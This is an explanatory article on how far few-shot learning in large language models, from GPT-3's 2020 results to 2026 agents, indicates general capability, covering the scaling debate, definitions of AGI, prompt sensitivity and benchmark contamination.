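# How far few-shot learning in large language models indicates general capability

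## What few-shot learning is and what "general" can mean

In work on large language models, few-shot learning means getting a model to do a task by putting a few worked examples in its prompt (the text it receives), with no further training. The idea is older than these models, but it drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-3 could do dozens of language tasks this way. Some observers concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as versatile as a person, was closer than they had thought. Whether they were right depends on what the examples in the prompt do and on what "general" means.

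### Pretraining, prompts and examples

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets them. Engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of L tokens, training pushes up the sum

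$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(x_l \mid x_1,\dots,x_{l-1}).$$

Nobody labels the text or marks which tasks it contains. A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model, and it only continues text.

The prompt is the text that the user supplies for the model to continue. To get a translation out of a base model, the user has to write something whose likeliest continuation is a translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, use English-to-French translation as their illustration. With no examples, a prompt of that sort could look like this:

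```
Translate English to French.
cheese =>
```

With one example:

```
Translate English to French.
bread => pain
cheese =>
```

And with three:

```
Translate English to French.
bread => pain
snow => neige
apple => pomme
cheese =>
```

These are the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. The number of examples is called K, so K is 3 in the last prompt. For GPT-3, K was usually between 10 and 100, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. In-context learning is the general name for adapting to a task from the text of the prompt alone. The model's weights don't change, so nothing carries over from one prompt to the next.

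The standard method in 2020 was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A team collected examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of inputs with correct outputs, and trained the model further on them. Fine-tuned models mostly still scored higher than GPT-3 did from its prompt. But every new task needed its own dataset, and, as Brown and colleagues point out, a large model trained on narrow data can pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its underlying skill. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 and used the same weights for every task.

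None of the three French pairs contains the word *fromage*, and someone who knew no French could not work it out from *pain*, *neige* and *pomme*. The vocabulary must already be in the model's weights. The examples indicate which task the user wants and what an answer should look like. Brown and colleagues agree that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". Using the examples to identify a task the model could already do is called task recognition, while using them to work out a rule it did not have is called task learning. The paper suggests that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words are more likely to involve task learning. It uses the term meta-learning, meaning that a model learns during training how to pick up tasks quickly later, to cover both possibilities, and it leaves open where GPT-3 fell between them.

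### How practice has changed since

Most users today type a plain request with no examples. This works because developers train the model further after pretraining. They fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, come from the same kind of further training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one recipe in detail. The researchers started from a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem the model generated 16 attempts. A simple program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required layout, and each attempt's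 reward r then counted relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. At this stage the researchers gave the model no human-written solutions to imitate. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

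The developers advise against giving the finished model any examples because few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that strong models given worked solutions in the prompt mostly did no better, or slightly worse, than with an instruction alone, and concluded that such examples mainly served to set the output format. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that even fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, now reason in steps with little prompting to do so.

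One exception is in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the same DeepSeek model sorted Amazon reviews into five grades with about 77% accuracy when given no examples and 91% when given 30. The right grade for a lukewarm review is partly a matter of convention, and 30 graded reviews probably convey that convention better than an instruction can. If so, the examples helped more by showing the model how the user wants reviews graded than by improving its ability to understand them.

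The other change is the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a command, such as one to run a program, the harness carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished.

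Current test suites reflect this. As of November 2026, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis averaged nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its stated policy is to give "clear instructions without examples or demonstrations". In the evaluation built on business projects, an agent may take up to 500 turns on a task, reading files and running code.

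Broad-task evidence from 2026 is rarely few-shot in the 2020 sense, and it bears on a somewhat different question. GPT-3's scores were surprising because it had been trained only to predict text, not to do the tasks. Recent gains come increasingly from work after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. Recent scores are therefore a better guide to what a system can do for its users, but weaker evidence that predicting text is enough to produce broad ability. Brown and colleagues had already thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, and they suggested reinforcement learning as one supplement.

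In-context learning still occurs. An agent on its three-hundredth turn works from a record of its earlier commands and errors, and van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning while a model is in use. But this learning is now harder to isolate than when researchers could vary K, the number of examples in the prompt, and plot the score.

### Three meanings of "general"

People who call a system general may mean any of three things, and few-shot results bear on each differently.

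The most common meaning of "general" is breadth, or doing many different tasks well. Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general across the range of human cognition. Researchers disagree about whether breadth is all-or-nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to an earlier division into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

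*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth by comparing AI systems with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, the same as GPT-4. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind, arguing that no system with finite resources could be strong at so vast a set of tasks and that the ability to adapt is the better target.

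That objection leads to skill-acquisition efficiency, which is generality in the sense of needing little experience to become good at something new. The phrase comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that a skill on its own proves little because developers with unlimited training data can produce as much of it as they like. Whether few-shot learning shows this efficiency depends on what counts as experience. A model that needs only a dozen examples looks like a quick learner, but Brown and colleagues note that GPT-3 went through far more text in pretraining than a person meets in a lifetime. If that text counts, the claim is much harder to defend, at least for any task the text had already covered.

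The third meaning is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though the company has since moved its emphasis elsewhere, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best argument for such definitions, that they track the consequence society cares about, and the usual objection, that economic value is not a property of a mind. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a generally intelligent system might be too slow or too expensive to employ, while a narrow one that predicts how proteins fold could be very valuable.

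A system can also be broad without learning efficiently. Gato, a single DeepMind network, was remarkably broad for 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports training it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the performance of the specialist system that supplied the training data.

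The researchers had also held back four tasks to test how well such a network could learn new ones. They wanted to demonstrate each task in the prompt, but a useful demonstration was too long to fit, so they fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on limited numbers of demonstrations. On the Atari game of boxing, a network starting from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones. The researchers suspected that boxing looked too different from everything else in the data.

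Gato did better on other new tasks. Its earlier robot data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained only on those demonstrations. Training on many tasks therefore helped when the new task resembled earlier ones, but the list of tasks Gato had mastered did not indicate which new tasks would fail to benefit.

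### From scores to forecasts

Some people expected AGI sooner because of GPT-3's results. Their reasoning has three steps, each of which needs its own support. They inferred the model's ability from its scores, its generality from that ability, and the dates and forms of advanced AI from that generality.

People infer ability from scores when they conclude that a model can read because it did well on a reading test. This inference requires that the test questions and close variants of them were absent from the training data. Their presence there is known as contamination. The score should also stay about the same when the questions change in ways that would not trouble a competent person, such as new names and numbers or a different layout. For an agent, it also matters how much of the score is due to the harness. Scores can also understate ability. Brown and colleagues give the example of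 a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash", which might defeat a person who had no idea what the table should contain. A zero-shot failure on such a request is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Inferring general ability from a particular skill feels natural because it works so well for people. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it through a general capacity to learn, which would also have worked for other things. A chess program may play well because of its programmers' ingenuity or data from a huge number of games, in which case its skill is no evidence of what else it could learn. Inferring breadth requires the tested tasks to be a fair sample of the untested ones. Whether they are is a real worry when, as heise online relays, systems that excel at complex problems still fail at counting objects.

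Showing that a system learns efficiently requires tests in which it improves at something unfamiliar and the experimenter knows how much relevant experience it had beforehand. Even demanding recent tests may not measure this. The business projects in the Artificial Analysis index run over several simulated weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run without its own earlier work, so the score doesn't show whether it would get better at the job. Showing that a system can do paid work requires separate evidence about its cost and reliability over long assignments.

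A measure of generality can be used to forecast dates only if it rises at a predictable rate and its upper end corresponds to the thing being forecast. The scores reported by Hendrycks and colleagues rose 30 points in two years, and a straight line at that pace reaches 100% around 2028. But the total can reach 100% only if long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero, improves, and the researchers say that their score does not directly predict automation.

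Predicting what form advanced AI will take requires assuming that it will be developed from the systems being tested. Someone who concluded from GPT-3 that a larger text predictor would be enough for advanced AI has already had to revise that view, because the leading systems now add reinforcement learning and a harness to the pretrained network.

The third step does not always require the second in its strictest sense. A system that learned new skills very inefficiently could still come to do most paid work if developers could afford to train it on one kind of work after another. The date at which it did so would depend heavily on the cost of that training, and a test of how quickly the system learned from a handful of examples would be a poor way to predict that date.

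## What GPT-3's few-shot scores showed in 2020

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design on 300 billion tokens each to test whether in-context learning improves with size. The models ranged from 125 million weights to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. They tested all eight on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings.

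On the 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, average zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and average few-shot scores rose faster. The researchers thought the widening gap might mean that larger models are better at learning from a prompt, but they warned against treating this average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". Results varied widely between benchmarks. The table compares some of GPT-3's scores with the best earlier result on the same benchmark. CoQA and QuAC give partial credit for overlapping words, and the rest are scored by accuracy.

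| Benchmark | Task | No examples | One | Several | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC | Teacher-student dialogue about a passage | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
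| RACE (high school) | English reading exam | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI (round 3) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

On TriviaQA, even without examples, GPT-3 beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from their weights alone. With one example, it matched a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On CoQA, it came close to the human score.

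GPT-3 fell far short of fine-tuned systems on RACE and QuAC, and extra examples barely helped. On ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%, the smaller models stayed at chance, and GPT-3 clearly beat chance only on the last of three sets of questions. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the tasks GPT-3 did badly on involved comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that a model that processes text only from left to right may be poorly suited to this. If so, these low scores partly reflect the network's design and are a poor measure of how well it learns from examples.

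On LAMBADA, examples helped GPT-3 without teaching it much. The answer is always the single word that ends the passage, but a text predictor isn't given that rule and may continue the sentence. The researchers therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions. With several solved questions in the prompt, GPT-3 gained ten points, while the smallest model fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. Models scored lower with one example than with none, perhaps because they needed several to recognise the pattern. So when the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores widens with model size, the reason may be that larger models are better at recognising a format rather than at acquiring skills.

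### Two curves

Brown and colleagues plotted scores against model size in many graphs, but only two focused on the number of examples in the prompt. Much of the later dispute was about how to interpret those two graphs.

In one task, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in larger models. This is roughly what we would expect if models were learning a procedure from demonstrations and larger models were learning it better.

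On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one per task and 73.2 with 32. The first example added nearly 11 points, and the next 31 together added about four.

Much of that first jump may have come from a single task, WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 0%, when guessing would have scored about 50%, so there was evidently a problem with the form of its answers. Even with 32 examples, it did no better than chance on the official test. But moving from 0% to 50% on one of eight tasks adds about six points to the average, which is over half of the gain from the first example.

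Between one example and 32, however, the smallest model's score fell from 54.4 to 50.2, while GPT-3's rose. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also compared GPT-3 with BERT, an earlier model that others had fine-tuned on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples. GPT-3 overtook it with fewer than eight examples per task. Going from one example to eight raised GPT-3's score about as much as fine-tuning on half a million additional examples from other datasets raised BERT's.

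### Tasks meant to be new

Ordinary text contains many facts, stories and translations. Brown and colleagues therefore also devised tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, to get closer to testing learning in the strict sense.

In the arithmetic tests, each prompt contained 50 solved problems. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions, a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Few of the test problems appeared in the training text, and GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, so it was probably calculating and not just recalling answers.

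Removing symbols was one of five tasks in which GPT-3 had to restore a distorted word. When the researchers rotated a word's letters, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", GPT-3's accuracy rose from 4% with no examples to 38% with 100. On the harder of two kinds of anagram, accuracy rose from 2% to 15%. No model could restore a word spelled backwards. Because GPT-3 could hardly do any of these tasks without examples, and such strings are rare in ordinary text, the researchers concluded that it "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they could not be certain.

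The wording of the prompts weakens that inference. The instruction for removing symbols was the same as for the anagrams, "unscramble the letters into a word", and did not mention symbols. A person might also have been unsure what to do until they saw an example. That could explain much of the rise from 8% to 45% after one example, but it explains the further rise to 67% less well, since the task should have been obvious by then.

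The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words. They wrote six definitions and a sentence using the first word, then had GPT-3 write sentences for the other five, keeping its first attempt at each. Given the definition of a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, GPT-3 wrote about one that the narrator's father keeps in the garage and drives to work. All five sentences were at least plausible, although "We screeghed at each other for several minutes" was an awkward use of a verb for swinging a sword. The researchers did not score the task or run it on a larger sample, so it doesn't show how reliably GPT-3 could use new words.

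These results did not settle whether GPT-3 was learning tasks or recognising them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote the possibility that the model "simply recognizes patterns seen during training", and later mention cases in between, such as recognising a familiar task in a new format.

### Gwern's case for scale

The essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took the scores as evidence that GPT-3 had learned how to learn, and proposed how this could happen without anyone designing the model to do so.

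A large network can predict the same text in many ways. Memorising is the quickest to learn and can be enough when the network has seen little data, which is why Gwern remarked that "neural nets are lazy". A list of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in the network than a method for adding. But only the list has to grow with each new sum in the training text, so given enough sums, the method becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

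Gwern then applied the same reasoning to tasks. Internet text contains an enormous number of them, each varying slightly from one document to the next. At some point, learning a general procedure for working out the current task from the text so far becomes easier than learning every variant separately. On this account, GPT-3 learned such a procedure, while GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, was too small or had too little training to do so.

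The essay argues more broadly that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", because as prediction improves, the remaining errors come increasingly from passages that depend on logic, physical causes or what a character knows. Gwern measures prediction error in bits per character, where blind guessing scores 8. With illustrative figures, the essay puts a model that uses only letter frequencies at about 5 bits, one that has learned English spelling at 3 to 4, and one whose sentences mostly make sense at about 2. People score around 0.7. Some of the remaining improvements look tiny. For example, a model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name gains less than 0.02 bits over one that guesses.

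This led to what Gwern called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with more data and computation, they need only train larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. GPT-3's prediction error had continued the downward trend set by smaller models, with no sign of levelling off. Gwern thought AGI would require more than predicting text. He called GPT-3 "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a far larger model, trained on video and robot data as well as text, at the core of a system that learns by reinforcement.

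Gwern also gave reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text in the world to teach a model the subtler things, or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever having to reason. The argument had once seemed to Gwern "too much like a magic trick", until GPT-3's success made it convincing. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, or who could say which abilities would appear if error fell further.

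That last admission matters because the argument about ideal prediction describes an end point, and does not show that each fall in error along the way makes a model better at learning. A model could also improve by storing more facts and more kinds of task and getting better at retrieving the right one. The account of how learning could emerge is plausible, but the main evidence that it had emerged in GPT-3 was the few-shot scores, which storage and retrieval would explain about as well.

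Gwern pointed out that low scores did not prove inability. GPT-3 receives text in tokens that often span several letters or digits, which makes spelling and long sums needlessly hard. Putting commas in the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

In *GPT-3*, a post from the days after the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the paper disappointing. Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and already thought that it had a remarkable general grasp of language. The post argued that few-shot scores were a poor way to show this grasp and did not show the new ability announced in the paper's title.

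Nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 could learn quickly, as people do, its scores should keep rising as it is given more examples, but on SuperGLUE they hardly rose. The symbol-removal curve was more impressive but seemed to have little to do with understanding language. The experiment with invented words seemed more remarkable than most of the others, because developmental linguists study the same ability in children and earlier models had struggled with it. Nostalgebraist did not understand why the researchers had carefully measured some 40 other tasks but given this one only a handful of trials.

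The most detailed criticism was of the arithmetic results. Suppose GPT-3 was working out the answers. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the sums in its training text, in which case the examples only had to indicate that the task was addition. That shouldn't take 50 of them. Nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example could add to the first 49, other than ruling out a system in which "52" means 37. Alternatively, GPT-3 might be able to infer the rules of any formal system, including fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. Then the examples would matter a great deal, because they would be the only guide to the rules. But such an ability would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that even the researchers believed GPT-3 had it.

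"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that GPT-3 scored 76.9% on two-digit addition with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50. The corresponding scores were 34%, 66% and 80% on three-digit addition, and 4%, 14% and 26% on four-digit addition. Examples after the first made little difference to the two-digit scores but clearly helped with the harder sums, although a person who knew how to add would not have needed them. GPT-3 may have learned something from these examples, or they may have made it apply an unreliable method more consistently. Tests of ordinary addition cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model could have learned addition before it saw the examples. Unfamiliar kinds of arithmetic are a better test, and researchers later used them, for example sums in base 9.

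Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found some experimental support for nostalgebraist's side the next year. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, they had two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate French into English. With ten examples in Brown and colleagues' format, the larger of the two scored 27.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With no examples and only the labels "French:" and "English:" around the phrase, it scored 33.3. Adding one example to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story, but with ten examples the score rose to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often serve to locate a task the model has already learned.

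Their evidence is narrow because it covers only one task, translation, which everybody agreed GPT-3 must have learned in pretraining. The smaller model did slightly worse with the bare labels than with the ten original examples, and neither model matched the 36 to 38 points that Brown and colleagues had reported with 64 examples. But the experiment shows that a badly worded zero-shot prompt can make examples look more useful than they are, which affects any argument based on the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores.

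### Replies and second thoughts

Several readers disagreed with nostalgebraist in the comments. One pointed out that on a number of tasks the smaller models had made little or no progress and then GPT-3 had suddenly improved, so tasks where scores were still flat might just need a larger model. Nostalgebraist replied that most of these jumps could not be distinguished from noise.

GPT-3's few-shot results showed clear gains with model size on some tasks and uneven ones on others. On two-digit addition, the three largest models scored 12%, 56% and 100% over 2,000 problems, differences too large to be sampling error. On the third round of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 led the next-largest model by nearly six points, several times the 1.2 points of random variation that Brown and colleagues estimated. But on RTE, a similar test, the four largest models scored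 56%, 50%, 61% and 73%, from smallest to largest, a trend too uneven to extrapolate safely.

The same reader argued that the paper mattered for what it showed about scaling, whether or not few-shot prompting was useful yet. The reader added that it was easy to call the results unsurprising without having made specific predictions. Nostalgebraist answered that existing trends already implied better scores from a larger model. Their main disagreement was over whether few-shot learning was on course to reach human level. Prediction error fell smoothly with model size, but few-shot scores on many tasks did not improve to match. Nostalgebraist thought that if language models were to be part of AGI, people would need a better way to draw on the models' knowledge, such as fine-tuning.

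Another reader objected to fake arithmetic as a test of general reasoning because many people would also fail to infer an unfamiliar operation from a few examples. Similar puzzles appear in IQ tests for this reason. The objection is a fair warning about interpreting failures, but it does not make success on ordinary arithmetic more informative.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, arguing that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion and that some additional evidence had since appeared against the idea. Nostalgebraist also thought the researchers had spent too much effort on matching BERT's results and too little on finding out what GPT-3 could newly do, but withdrew the remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable, accepting that it was valuable to know what happens at a much larger scale. Nostalgebraist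 still maintained that large models are fundamentally like small ones, but acknowledged having treated this as settled when it was not. Nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 on that basis.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern conceded much less, writing that scaling was still working, that "the curves have not bent", and that several large laboratories had adopted the approach. Gwern did expect the number of weights to stop growing for a while, because new research had found that existing models were undertrained for their size. Further scaling would for now mean more data and computation per weight.

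The review also made predictions for the next two years, and Gwern has since added notes on how they turned out. Gwern considers the worst miss to be the forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's popularity soon pushed them into doing so. Two other predictions bear more directly on generality. The first was that models would go on learning throughout their use if developers simply kept training them. Gwern notes that research strongly supports this but that nobody yet does it in practice. The second concerned a larger successor to Gato, DeepMind's network for hundreds of different tasks. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* left open whether the successor would generalise remarkably well, because a network with so many tasks to learn might have to memorise a great deal before learning how to learn became worthwhile.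 DeepMind turned to building a competitor to ChatGPT instead, and Gwern lists the result as "Unknown".

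## How few-shot scores are measured and what distorts them

Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed about what GPT-3's scores meant. But a score depends partly on how the researchers ran the test and on what was in the model's training data.

### From prompt to score

For every test question, Brown and colleagues drew K solved examples at random, normally from the benchmark's training set. They separated the examples with line breaks, added an instruction for some tasks, and put the unsolved question last. More examples usually but not always helped, so when a benchmark came with development questions (labelled questions for adjusting a method before the real test), they tried a few values of K on those and kept the best.

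They then had to turn GPT-3's output into a mark. When a task called for free text, GPT-3 wrote an answer and a program compared it with the reference answer, either requiring an exact match or giving credit for overlap. On multiple-choice questions GPT-3 wrote nothing. The researchers computed the probability it gave to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counted the likeliest option as its answer. Long options tend to get low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the researchers usually compared probabilities per token. On three benchmarks they used a different ratio:

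$$\frac{P(\text{option}\mid\text{question})}{P(\text{option}\mid\text{a generic cue such as "Answer:"})}.$$

This prevents a phrase from being chosen merely because it is common. The researchers used it on those three because it raised scores on the development questions.

Raw percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks. Guessing earns 50% on a yes-or-no test, 25% with four options and almost nothing on open trivia questions. The usual correction is

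$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{maximum}-\text{chance}},$$

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. On the third round of ANLI, where guessing earns about 33%, GPT-3 scored 40.2% with examples and the best earlier system 48.3%. The corrected scores are 0.10 and 0.22, so GPT-3 had less than half of the earlier system's margin over guessing. Its zero-shot score of 0% on WiC becomes −1, far below the 0 that guessing would earn.

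Brown and colleagues averaged accuracy over their 42 benchmarks without correcting for guessing. A one-point gain on a two-option test therefore counted the same as a one-point gain on trivia, although the two-option gain covers twice as much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

### Order, format and the search for a good prompt

Two researchers who follow these steps with the same model can get very different scores. *Order Matters* reviewed research on these differences in 2025, and *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) gives some of the earliest figures. When GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic with four examples in the prompt, it averaged 61.0%, with a spread of about 11 points between prompts. On another classification task, the spread was 19 points.

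Part of the problem was that GPT-3 favoured some answers whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* corrects for this by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A", measuring which answers it favours, and rescaling its probabilities to cancel the preference. On the news stories, this raised the four-example average to 85.9% and cut the spread to 1.3 points. Going from no examples to eight raised accuracy from 43.9% to 79.1% without the correction, but only from 73.9% to 84.3% with it. Most of the apparent learning from examples on this task was therefore the removal of a bias. The correction did not help everywhere, and it made no difference to GPT-3's zero-shot score on the inference test RTE.

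The order of the examples alone can matter as much. Four examples can be arranged in 24 ways, and Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that some orders of the same examples gave nearly the best published results while others did no better than guessing. This happened even with the largest models of the time, and an order that worked well for one model did not work well for another.

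Prompt format has a similar effect. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the format of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. In the most extreme case they report, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so a comparison that uses a single format may favour one model by accident.

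*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) argues that trying many prompts on a large labelled set and keeping the best defeats the purpose of few-shot learning, which is to need few labelled examples. Earlier work had chosen prompts this way, but someone with only eight labelled examples could not. The paper tested two ways of choosing a prompt with only the few examples available. One holds back some of the examples to check a prompt built from the rest, and the other favours prompts under which the model predicts the examples' labels well. Both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with a large labelled set.

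The objection applies to GPT-3's scores to some extent, since Brown and colleagues used development questions to choose K and some of their scoring rules. How much this matters depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that does well with one carefully chosen prompt has the ability in some form, however many labelled questions were used to find that prompt. But the score is then weak evidence about skill-acquisition efficiency, because K no longer counts all the labelled data used to obtain it.

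Models released after 2021 have also been sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of ordering them, found that order was still significant and that it was hard to identify orders that worked well in every case. The size of the effect in the leading models of 2026 is unclear. It matters less in practice now that most prompts contain no examples. The wording of the instructions can still matter, as can the harness when the system is an agent.

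### Leaked questions

Brown and colleagues intended to remove every benchmark question from GPT-3's training text. A bug in their filter left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on scores afterwards. They flagged each test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged questions with its score on the whole benchmark. They flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed.

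Many of the questions flagged as leaked into the training text were false alarms. The researchers flagged over 90% of the questions in QuAC and two other reading tests, but wherever they checked, the training text contained the passage and not the questions with their answers. The training text did contain 132 of the puzzles in Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the unflagged ones. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 did three points worse on the unflagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, had the same drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier.

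They acknowledged that clean questions may be easier or harder than leaked ones for reasons unrelated to the leak, which is a weakness of the whole method. Matching runs of words also misses leaked questions that have been paraphrased.

Writing new questions avoids both problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The writers had no help from any language model. Human solvers got through about 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones in 15 minutes, and people could barely tell the two sets apart.

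Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Even so, their scores partly reflected real ability. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with more than 25 times as many weights.

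Some developers now check for overlap in meaning as well as shared runs of words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for identical passages and near-duplicates, then for tasks that are close in meaning. The search for similar meaning can catch a paraphrase that GPT-3's filter would have missed. However, the comparison covers only that training set, and the underlying model may have been trained on the test items during pretraining.

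### Leaked tasks

A model that was not trained on a benchmark's test questions may still have been trained on thousands of other questions from that benchmark, with answers. Li and Flanigan (2023) argue in *Task Contamination* that such a model is no longer doing the task zero-shot or few-shot, whatever its prompt contains.

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification tasks. For each model, they separated the datasets published before its training data was collected from those published afterwards. They compared the model's accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Models beat this baseline much more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign of contamination. In 51 pairings of a model with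 a dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model showed no sign of contamination on this test. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairings.

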